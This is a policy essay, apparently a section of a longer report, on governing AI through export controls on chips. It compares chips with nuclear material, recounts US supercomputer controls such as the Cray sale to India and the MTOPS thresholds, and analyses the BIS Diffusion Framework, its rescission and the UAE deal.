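Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and computing capacity that one customer is using is not available to another. Neither is true of a published algorithm. American officials learned this in the 1970s, when they tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

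Large clusters are easier to detect than single chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so its owner needs power lines, permits and a very large building, while a single chip fits in a suitcase. Satellite images can reveal a data center but not what its chips are computing. An operator could also hide a data center underground or inside a factory, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

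Chips are easy to count, and their specifications give a fair idea of what a given number can do. Officials have no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. Chip production is also concentrated. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

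| Component | Can a supplier withhold it? | Can outsiders detect it? | Can officials count it? | Who can make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes, until the buyer has its own plant | Large plants, yes; small stocks, rarely | Yes, by weight, with some measurement error | A small number of states |
| AI chips | Yes, but customers can rent them from abroad | Large clusters, yes; single chips, no | Yes, by number and performance | A few firms, mostly through TSMC |
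| EUV lithography machines | Yes, along with parts and servicing | Yes, each one fills a room | Yes, ASML ships a few dozen a year | One firm |
| Model weights | Only until someone copies them | No | No | Few can train a leading model, but anyone can copy one |

The lithography machine does best on all four properties, but refusing to sell it works slowly because this doesn't affect chips that already exist. Weights do worst. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

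AI chips fall between the two, and they could become harder to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware controls is getting shorter. If more countries learn to make good chips, suppliers will no longer be able to withhold them, though inspectors could still count them.

### Telling military use from civilian use

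A component that is easy to count can still be hard to govern if nobody can tell what its owner is doing with it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 military technologies to learn why states had agreed to limit some and not others. They explain the pattern by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

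A government needs closer inspection to catch cheating when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, closer inspection also exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Warships are widely used but easy to recognize by their guns and armor, so the naval powers could limit them in 1922 without inspectors. Nuclear technology is harder to judge by sight, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear sites are isolated, and an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of a country's forces, so states could accept intrusive inspections.

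Agreements mostly fail when a technology is deeply integrated and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Anti-satellite weapons are an example. Almost any maneuvering satellite could serve as one, and neither superpower wanted the other to examine its satellites. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

Their evidence applies only indirectly to controlled diffusion, because they studied limits that states negotiated on weapons and left components such as microprocessors out of their data. A chip supplier is in a stronger position than a party to arms talks, because it can make inspection a condition of sale. The theory is therefore a more serious warning about an agreement between Washington and Beijing than about one between Washington and Abu Dhabi, at least while Abu Dhabi has no other supplier.

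*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the theory to the large clusters that train leading models. Daley considers them easier to monitor than biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, but harder than missile silos. A cluster is visible, but the same one may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector who studies its network traffic to check a declared training run could also learn how the developer organizes its work.

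Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement then use the doubts to demand more intrusive inspection. This is a reason to prefer rules that can be checked by counting chips and confirming their location. Checking such rules reveals much less than checking rules about what the chips may compute, though it also gives less assurance.

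### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that AI has uses in every sector, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

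Horowitz and Kahn's most important objection is that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as reliably as fissile material. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time, but they think AI governance should rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

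*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the fullest proposal on the other side. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state until an international AI agency found that the state complied with the agency's safeguards. Members would begin with a registry that gives each chip an identity number, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and only later make access depend on the agency's findings.

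Belfield answers the objection about inputs by comparing suppliers. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The chip firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the agreement. The controls would also leave most of the electronics trade alone, because they would cover roughly one in 400,000 chips. Buyers cannot rely on stockpiles for long, because chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. This gives chip suppliers leverage after delivery that plutonium suppliers lack, since plutonium remains usable for much longer.

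Plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured products, not scarce minerals as Horowitz and Kahn call them. As with chips, control is possible because they are difficult to make. Algorithms give Horowitz and Kahn a better reply, because the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Physics, by contrast, fixes the amount of plutonium in a bomb within fairly narrow limits, so the IAEA has been able to use the same 8 kg figure for decades. Belfield had already conceded that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

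Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree with Belfield that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on finite physical inputs, but they see a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear programmes and no such line in AI. Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that the nuclear line is less sharp, since one enrichment plant can serve both purposes. Nuclear inspectors can, however, measure the share of uranium-235, which rises as material gets closer to weapons use. AI regulators need an equivalent measure, and the usual candidate is the amount of computation.

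### Supercomputer controls and the Cray sale to India

American officials have tried to control computing power with numerical limits before. From the 1980s to the 2000s, they restricted exports of supercomputers, and later of a wider class of "high-performance computers", mainly because these machines could help design nuclear weapons and missiles. They sorted countries into tiers, set performance limits for each tier, and attached security conditions to sales.

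India's purchase of an American supercomputer shows how such conditions worked. In the mid-1980s India wanted a machine to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 on slower machines. US officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it for weapons. They asked that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and by December 1986 US officials had reportedly dropped both demands.

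In October 1987, the United States and India agreed on the $20 million sale of a one-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24 that India had requested. It was the first American sale of such an advanced computer to a non-Western country with close Soviet ties, according to the Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In 1987, an Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the smaller model met India's needs and used the same type of processor as the larger one.

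The computer went to a weather center in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The conditions seem to have had some effect. In 1992 the Times of India complained that scientists had been unable to use the machine for urgent work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles (cited in a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery*, 2021).

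A second sale failed after American agencies argued for two years about how to prevent the computer's use for weapons. Cray had built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India withdrew in December 1992. By then the machine was out of date, and Cray could not find another buyer. Indian engineers had meanwhile built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, although far weaker than Cray's best. The Param cost $350,000, and 14 buyers had ordered one, including two research institutes in Russia.

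A Cray executive said Washington had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, argued instead that India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy. The dates weaken the executive's claim a little, because in 1988, before the second sale ran into trouble, India founded the center that built the Param. The earlier refusal of the XMP-24 is a more likely reason for founding it. Milhollin's claim is hard to test, since nobody knows what Indian weapons scientists would have done with a better computer, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without one.

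The refusal did not last either. IBM installed a supercomputer at the same institute in 1994 and upgraded it twice in 1997, to about four times its original speed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*.

### The race to raise the limit

The regulators measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cautions that MTOPS measures raw speed, not how well a machine performs a particular task. The most important limit applied to tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence.

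| Date announced or introduced | Limit for tier 3 without a licence (MTOPS) | Limit for tier 2 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | 20,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | None, after a merger with tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | None |

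Before 1996 the general limit was 1,500 MTOPS. BIS's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* records the merger of the top two tiers, and BIS's archived *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* dates several of the other changes. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. In a 1999 statement that BIS published, the administration said it wanted a policy that would "remain effective for at least six months", and it announced the next increase seven months later.

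The increases followed a method that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart set out in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They argued that a useful limit must lie between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the power of the best computers the government can no longer control, either because manufacturers sell so many through so many dealers or because buyers can easily upgrade smaller ones. The ceiling is the power that important military applications need. If the floor rises above the ceiling, no such limit is possible and the control has no purpose.

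A 1995 estimate put the floor, the lowest limit that could be enforced, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or above 10,000, so there was still some room for a limit. The civilian limit of January 1996 matched the floor projected for 1997.

GAO, Congress's auditor, criticized the Stanford study for offering too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for not examining what countries of concern could do with them. GAO also found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and the machines that Russia, China and India had built appeared to be limited. The main supplier countries were therefore still restricting sales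 when the United States began its fastest series of threshold increases. The pressure to raise the threshold came largely from the volume of ordinary American products.

Raising the limit also ended the security conditions on machines that fell below it. Licensing officials had opposed the sale of a Cray to a secret Israeli military site that American staff could not visit. After the threshold for a supercomputer rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer needed a security plan and the sale could go ahead, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

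The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military. In 1997 exporters shipped several computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over sales to one of the laboratories and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress made exporters notify the Commerce Department of planned sales to tier 3 countries, but the requirement lapsed in March 2001, when the licence limit rose to 85,000 MTOPS.

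The security conditions remained fairly strict for the largest machines. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, archived in 2004, called for a signed security plan from most tier 3 buyers. Applicants had to add up the computing power of the machines already on site and identify anyone who would use the computer over a network. These conditions did not apply to buyers whose machines were all small enough not to need a licence.

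In late 2000 a buyer could get around the limit by importing any number of computers rated just under 28,000 MTOPS and connecting them. Two NASA researchers, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, had linked 16 ordinary personal computers in 1994 into a cluster that divided a calculation among them, and others soon copied the design with many more machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the whole system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not prevent such clusters.

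Clusters were a poor substitute for supercomputers in simulations where each part of the calculation constantly depends on the others, because a cluster's processors exchanged data slowly. The excluded countries therefore caught up later in practice than they did in MTOPS. But the government had lost its main reason for setting the limit at a particular machine. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, GAO found that the official justification focused on the availability of such computers and did not answer several questions that the law required it to address. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new measure.

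### From MTOPS to TPP

The present measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

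BIS's October 2023 rule required a licence to send data-center chips to China and a number of other countries if their TPP was 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, it also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter was high enough. This was an improvement on controls based on MTOPS, which gave regulators no good way to deal with clusters.

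TPP still leaves out some of what makes a chip useful, including memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400, under a sixth of the H100's, but gave it faster memory. Training a large model depends heavily on arithmetic, but running one for users often depends more on how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, and the H20 performed well at this. BIS began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025.

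In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make the more basic criticism that officials chose to control computation because it is easy to count, then began to treat it as the danger itself. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as one of Nvidia's leading data-center chips. Any chip limit strict enough to stop that would also restrict ordinary commerce. Gupta and Reddie add that because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, commercial bargaining alone determines where the limit is set.

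Some proposals would tie limits to tests of what systems can do. Such tests are useful, but a regulator can usually run them only after the developer has trained the model and the weights exist. Computation is a poor measure of danger, but it is available early. It makes most sense as a measure for general-purpose models at the frontier and very little for a small model that guides a drone.

### How fast a threshold erodes

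A limit on computing power weakens even if nobody breaks it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

BIS's rule on remote access uses a limit of 12 million TPP, which is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Each H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice training might achieve 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Over 90 days the cluster performs:

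750 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that a leading developer has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs that outside researchers had estimated by 2025. This is 217 times what the small cluster can do. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the cluster can reproduce the model's capability after t years, where g^t = 217. Solving for t gives:

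t = ln(217) / ln(g)

The answer depends heavily on g, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho et al., 2024), which analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text. The paper found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. Later work by Ho and others combined many benchmarks into one scale and suggested somewhat faster progress, so 6 is a reasonable middle value.

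The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how little computation later models used to match the scores of earlier leading models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years until 750 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.9 |
| 6 times | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 1.3 |

None of these rates is well established. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so researchers have to estimate it. Scher's figure also includes gains from better data and from training on the outputs of stronger models, as well as from better algorithms. That makes it relevant to a country trying to catch up, but it may not apply to one with no access to those outputs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the historical gain appears only in large training runs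 and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, a developer with a small cluster may benefit less than the average rate implies.

The date also depends on other assumptions. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the operations that the cluster can perform without changing its TPP, which would bring the date forward by about seven months at a threefold yearly gain. Ten clusters working together would bring it forward by about two years at the same rate. Linked computers have posed this problem before, and it is harder to solve if the clusters are in different countries.

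By then, the small cluster would have caught up only with an old model, because the leaders benefit from the same efficiency improvements and also buy more chips. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months. If that pace continued for the three years in the middle case, the leaders' training runs would use 64 times as much computation, and their lead over the small cluster would grow from a factor of 217 to almost 14,000.

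Whether this is reassuring depends on the harm. In a military or economic contest, the distance to the leader matters, and a fixed limit could preserve it for a long time. But if a certain level of capability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, that person doesn't need the newest model, and the limit delays them only by the years in the table. The delay could be even shorter because, as Daley notes, developers can now add capabilities without a new training run by letting a finished model reason for longer.

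A regulator trying to guard against a fixed level of danger would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors stopping the development of more advanced AI, warns that limits on computing power would no longer work if a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model. The supercomputer regulators faced only commercial pressure to raise their limit, and in response they raised it six times in six years. Regulators of AI computing power will face the same pressure as ordinary chips get faster, even as the security case for lowering the limit grows stronger.

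## Setting the terms of access to AI chips

The supercomputer rules limited the power of each machine. In the Diffusion Framework of January 2025, BIS instead limited the total computing power a country or company could accumulate, and it let buyers raise their limit by accepting security commitments. The Framework is worth studying even though BIS never enforced it, because American officials set out in one public document what they wanted from buyers and what buyers would get in return. They have published much less about the deals that followed.

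### Three groups of countries

The BIS rule, archived in AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted countries into three groups. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could import any number of AI chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to buyers in other groups without permission. The most restricted group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, whose licence applications BIS would deny by default. More than 100 countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

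A company's treatment depended on where it and its parent were headquartered and on where its data center was. BIS would have treated a Chinese-owned data center in Germany as Chinese.

BIS capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A chip with twice the TPP would use twice as much of the cap. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications until a country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement that, according to the White House, aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

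Small orders needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. One company could receive about 1,700 H100s a year this way. The White House expected most orders to fall below that limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users. BIS would vet such a company once, and the company could then import chips without applying for a licence each time. A company from the middle group needed a separate "national" validation for each country where it wanted to operate.

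| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in H100s or equivalent | Who shares the limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700 a year | One company | A signed statement about use and resale |
| Ordinary licence | 50,000 in total, 2025–2027 | All unvalidated buyers in the country | A licence application with a purchase order |
| Ordinary licence after a government agreement | Up to 100,000 in total | The same buyers | Assurances from the country's government |
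| National validation | 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 in 2027 | One company in one country | Security, reporting and supply-chain requirements |

BIS offered "universal" validation only to companies with headquarters in the first group. These companies could build in many countries under a single approval, but they could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group and no more than 7 percent in any one of its countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore have put 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times as many as all unvalidated buyers there could have imported under the basic cap. The White House said openly that it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

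The law firm Steptoe (2025) explains that BIS set the ceilings for national validation to keep data centers in the middle group at least twelve months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models.

### What a validated company had to accept

A validated company had to bring its data centers up to FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle its unclassified data. An outside assessor had to certify this every year. The company also needed windowless server rooms, hardware and software that could detect tampering, and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

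The conditions required the company to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers, disclose joint ventures with Chinese firms and report most Chinese ownership stakes. It could not have ties to the military or intelligence customers that American export rules restrict. It was also responsible for preventing the use of its chips for unlawful surveillance or censorship.

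Twice a year the company had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged or resold. A nationally validated company also had to provide a list of its customers and show that it could check whether its chips had left the country. This is close to the bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use, and in one respect easier, because chips are separate objects and the numbers should match exactly. BIS could examine records and visit sites, but it committed only to "periodic" reviews, with no fixed intervals like the IAEA's.

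BIS also restricted how validated companies could use their chips. Without permission, a validated company could not train one of the most advanced closed models outside the first group of countries, or rent out computing power to a middle-group company for that purpose. It could fine-tune such a model (train it further for a particular use) if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training. It could run models for customers freely. Middle-group countries would have had wide use of advanced AI but little chance to develop their own leading models on validated companies' chips.

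### One company's choice

Suppose a Polish cloud company wanted 20,000 H100s in 2025 and 60,000 by the end of 2026. With ordinary licences it could probably have imported the first 20,000, which would have used two-fifths of Poland's cap of 50,000. It could not have reached 60,000 under that cap. If the Polish government had signed an agreement that doubled the cap to 100,000, the company could have reached 60,000 only if all other unvalidated Polish buyers together had taken 40,000 or fewer. Each buyer would therefore have had a reason to apply before the others used up the allowance.

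National validation would have given the company its own ceiling of about 270,000 at the end of 2026. Its new chips would also have stopped counting against Poland's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains this with a similar example. In return, the company would have had to meet the security standard, remove Chinese equipment and disclose its customers. The Polish government would also have needed an arrangement with Washington, and BIS could have revoked the validation if either government withdrew from it.

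Much of the cost of validation is fixed, because a company must secure its buildings and hire an assessor whether it owns 5,000 chips or 50,000. A company that needed only 5,000 would probably have chosen an ordinary licence. A company that wanted 60,000 had only two dependable options, which were to get validated or to rent capacity from an American provider with universal validation. The low national cap was the main source of American leverage because it gave large buyers a reason to accept security terms they would otherwise have avoided.

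### The control on model weights

The Framework also introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models. According to Steptoe, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which cost about $70 million in computing at the time. By default, BIS would deny licences for recipients headquartered outside the first group. It also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers produced in data centers using controlled chips.

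BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone could download, and used their performance to set the threshold for controlling closed models. A closed model needed no licence if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This threshold worked like the floor in the Stanford study of supercomputers, but a developer in any country, including China, could raise it by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

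### Arguments for and against the Framework

Supporters wanted to close a gap in the earlier controls, under which Chinese buyers could still get restricted chips through companies in third countries. Steptoe cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers might bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, and adds that the true figure may have been much higher. A national cap limits the damage from weak enforcement. Even if every chip licensed to unvalidated buyers in one country had ended up in China, China would have gained at most 50,000 H100s over three years, or 100,000 if that country had a government agreement.

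In a 2025 RAND analysis, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Lennart Heim wrote that a second purpose was to use U.S. dominance in chips to spread security standards to foreign data centers, while keeping the largest concentrations of computing power at home and in allied countries. He stressed that the result would depend on how well BIS carried out the policy.

Anthropic supported the Framework in its April 2025 comment, *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, but asked for three changes. It wanted middle-group countries with strong data center security to be able to obtain more chips through government agreements, a lower limit for orders without a licence, and more money for enforcement. The Framework set the limit at 1,700 H100s a year per buyer. BIS counted small orders by ultimate owner, so ten shell companies with concealed ownership could together have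 obtained 17,000 a year without a licence. Former officials suggested lowering the limit to 500 chips per buyer, according to Steptoe.

Microsoft criticized the caps, as did Nvidia and AMD, which warned of losing buyers to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the policy had sent 120 nations a message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI, ABC News reported. Neither side's predictions were disinterested, since these companies wanted to sell more chips and cloud services abroad and Anthropic stood to benefit from limiting its foreign competitors' access to chips.

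In 2025 China had few chips to offer. Steptoe estimated that China's best chip was four years behind American chips and that its total computing power was about a tenth of America's. A middle-group country that rejected the American terms that year would have had trouble filling a large data center. The companies' warning was more plausible as a forecast for the end of the decade, because governments plan data centers years ahead and may avoid a supplier that can change their allowance every year.

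The objections of partner governments were harder to answer. Ten EU members were in the first group and the other 17 were in the middle one, although they all trade in a single market. A spokesman for the European Commission said that EU countries were "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk", and Steptoe reports that Poland and Israel resented their placement. BIS could defend the division of the EU only by showing that chips were less secure in, say, Poland than in Spain.

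Steptoe also presents the ceilings as very small compared with demand. A nationally validated company's chips in 2027 would have used about 0.2 gigawatts of power, while Goldman Sachs predicted that AI data centers would add 68 gigawatts to world demand by then. This exaggerates the shortage because it compares one company in one country with the whole world, and BIS did not limit how many companies could be validated. The limit was much tighter for a country without a validated company.

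### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Framework. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it, arguing that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the Framework in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Older requirements remained, including licences for chips bound for China and most of the Middle East.

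BIS also warned that using Chinese-designed AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend "risks violating" American export rules. The warning put pressure on every foreign company to avoid Huawei's AI chips but, unlike the G42 deal, included no benefit in return.

The administration planned to replace the caps with country-by-country agreements, as Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported. BIS had also promised a replacement rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

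Meanwhile, the Framework's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, and exporters relied on a press release for assurance that BIS would not enforce most of it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the press release legally counted as a rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under a 2023 requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the doubt about this to how the Framework was rolled back.

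BIS formally rescinded the Framework in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed the country groups, the small-order exemption and the validation programme for data centers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It kept jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The same rule also restricted remote access and required licences for five more countries.

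BIS also abolished the licence requirement for closed model weights. This changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced the requirement. But the Framework had controlled chips and weights together, on the reasoning that a country denied large numbers of chips could benefit almost as much from a copy of a finished model. Washington now sets terms for the chips, while an American developer can store a model's weights in most foreign data centers without a licence.

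The new rule may not be stable either. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

### The UAE deal, step by step

The UAE's current terms for access to AI chips developed through decisions made over more than two years. The first came in 2024, when G42 broke with Huawei and with its own Chinese investments. According to Steptoe, the Biden administration also required G42 to introduce new security measures. In September 2024, the United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner.

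In May 2025 President Donald Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the UAE agreed on terms for cooperation in AI. The White House announced that the UAE would invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and would bring its security regulations closer to American ones. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Under the Framework, the UAE's basic cap would have been equivalent to 50,000 H100s over three years, plus whatever validated companies installed.

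In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave its first large approvals for Gulf companies. It authorized G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to each receive exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each approval was larger than the basic cap that the Framework would have set for the company's whole country. The department did not publish the security and reporting requirements it attached to the approvals.

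On 10 July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE. It moved the country into a favored export category that includes most American allies, and it exempted a list of approved recipients from chip licences altogether. The regulation appears in the government's official journal as Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list had three parts:

- all UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
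- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

G42's approval lasts 270 days and expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. BIS did not explain whether becoming a U.S. company means moving headquarters, changing owners or just incorporating in the United States. American ownership would give Washington lasting influence over the company, while a new place of incorporation might change little about who controls its data centers.

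The July rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can import. It also leaves unclear whether the November 2025 security and reporting conditions apply to chips that G42 now receives without a licence. Other restrictions still apply, including the ban on supplying prohibited military users. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works with the local authorities to prevent diversion.

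Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS will consider the applicant's record and ability to comply, but it has published no data center standard for this decision comparable to the Framework's. BIS also announced it would look favorably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is not on the list.

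BIS's stated reasons for the upgrade went well beyond AI. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the defense partnership, the UAE's support for American security interests and its commitments to protect sensitive technology. In the rule, BIS also mentioned Emirati help during a recent American military operation and investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The upgrade also gave approved government bodies and American companies, but not G42, easier access to some military, satellite and nuclear-power items.

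The November 2026 rule changed little for the UAE. In July, BIS had kept the UAE's chip licence requirement by continuing to enforce part of the Framework's worldwide requirement there. When it removed the worldwide requirement, it needed a separate one for the UAE. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, chips going to the UAE now need a licence unless every entity involved is preapproved. An approved company therefore cannot import chips on behalf of an unapproved customer without a licence.

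Saudi Arabia has no comparable list. Humain received the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, but it still needs licences for further purchases under the older controls that cover most of the Middle East. Nothing BIS has published suggests that Humain's data centers are less secure than G42's, and the difference in treatment shows how much a deal's terms can depend on a country's wider relations with Washington.

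### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications, and to name the countries where they want to sell them. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

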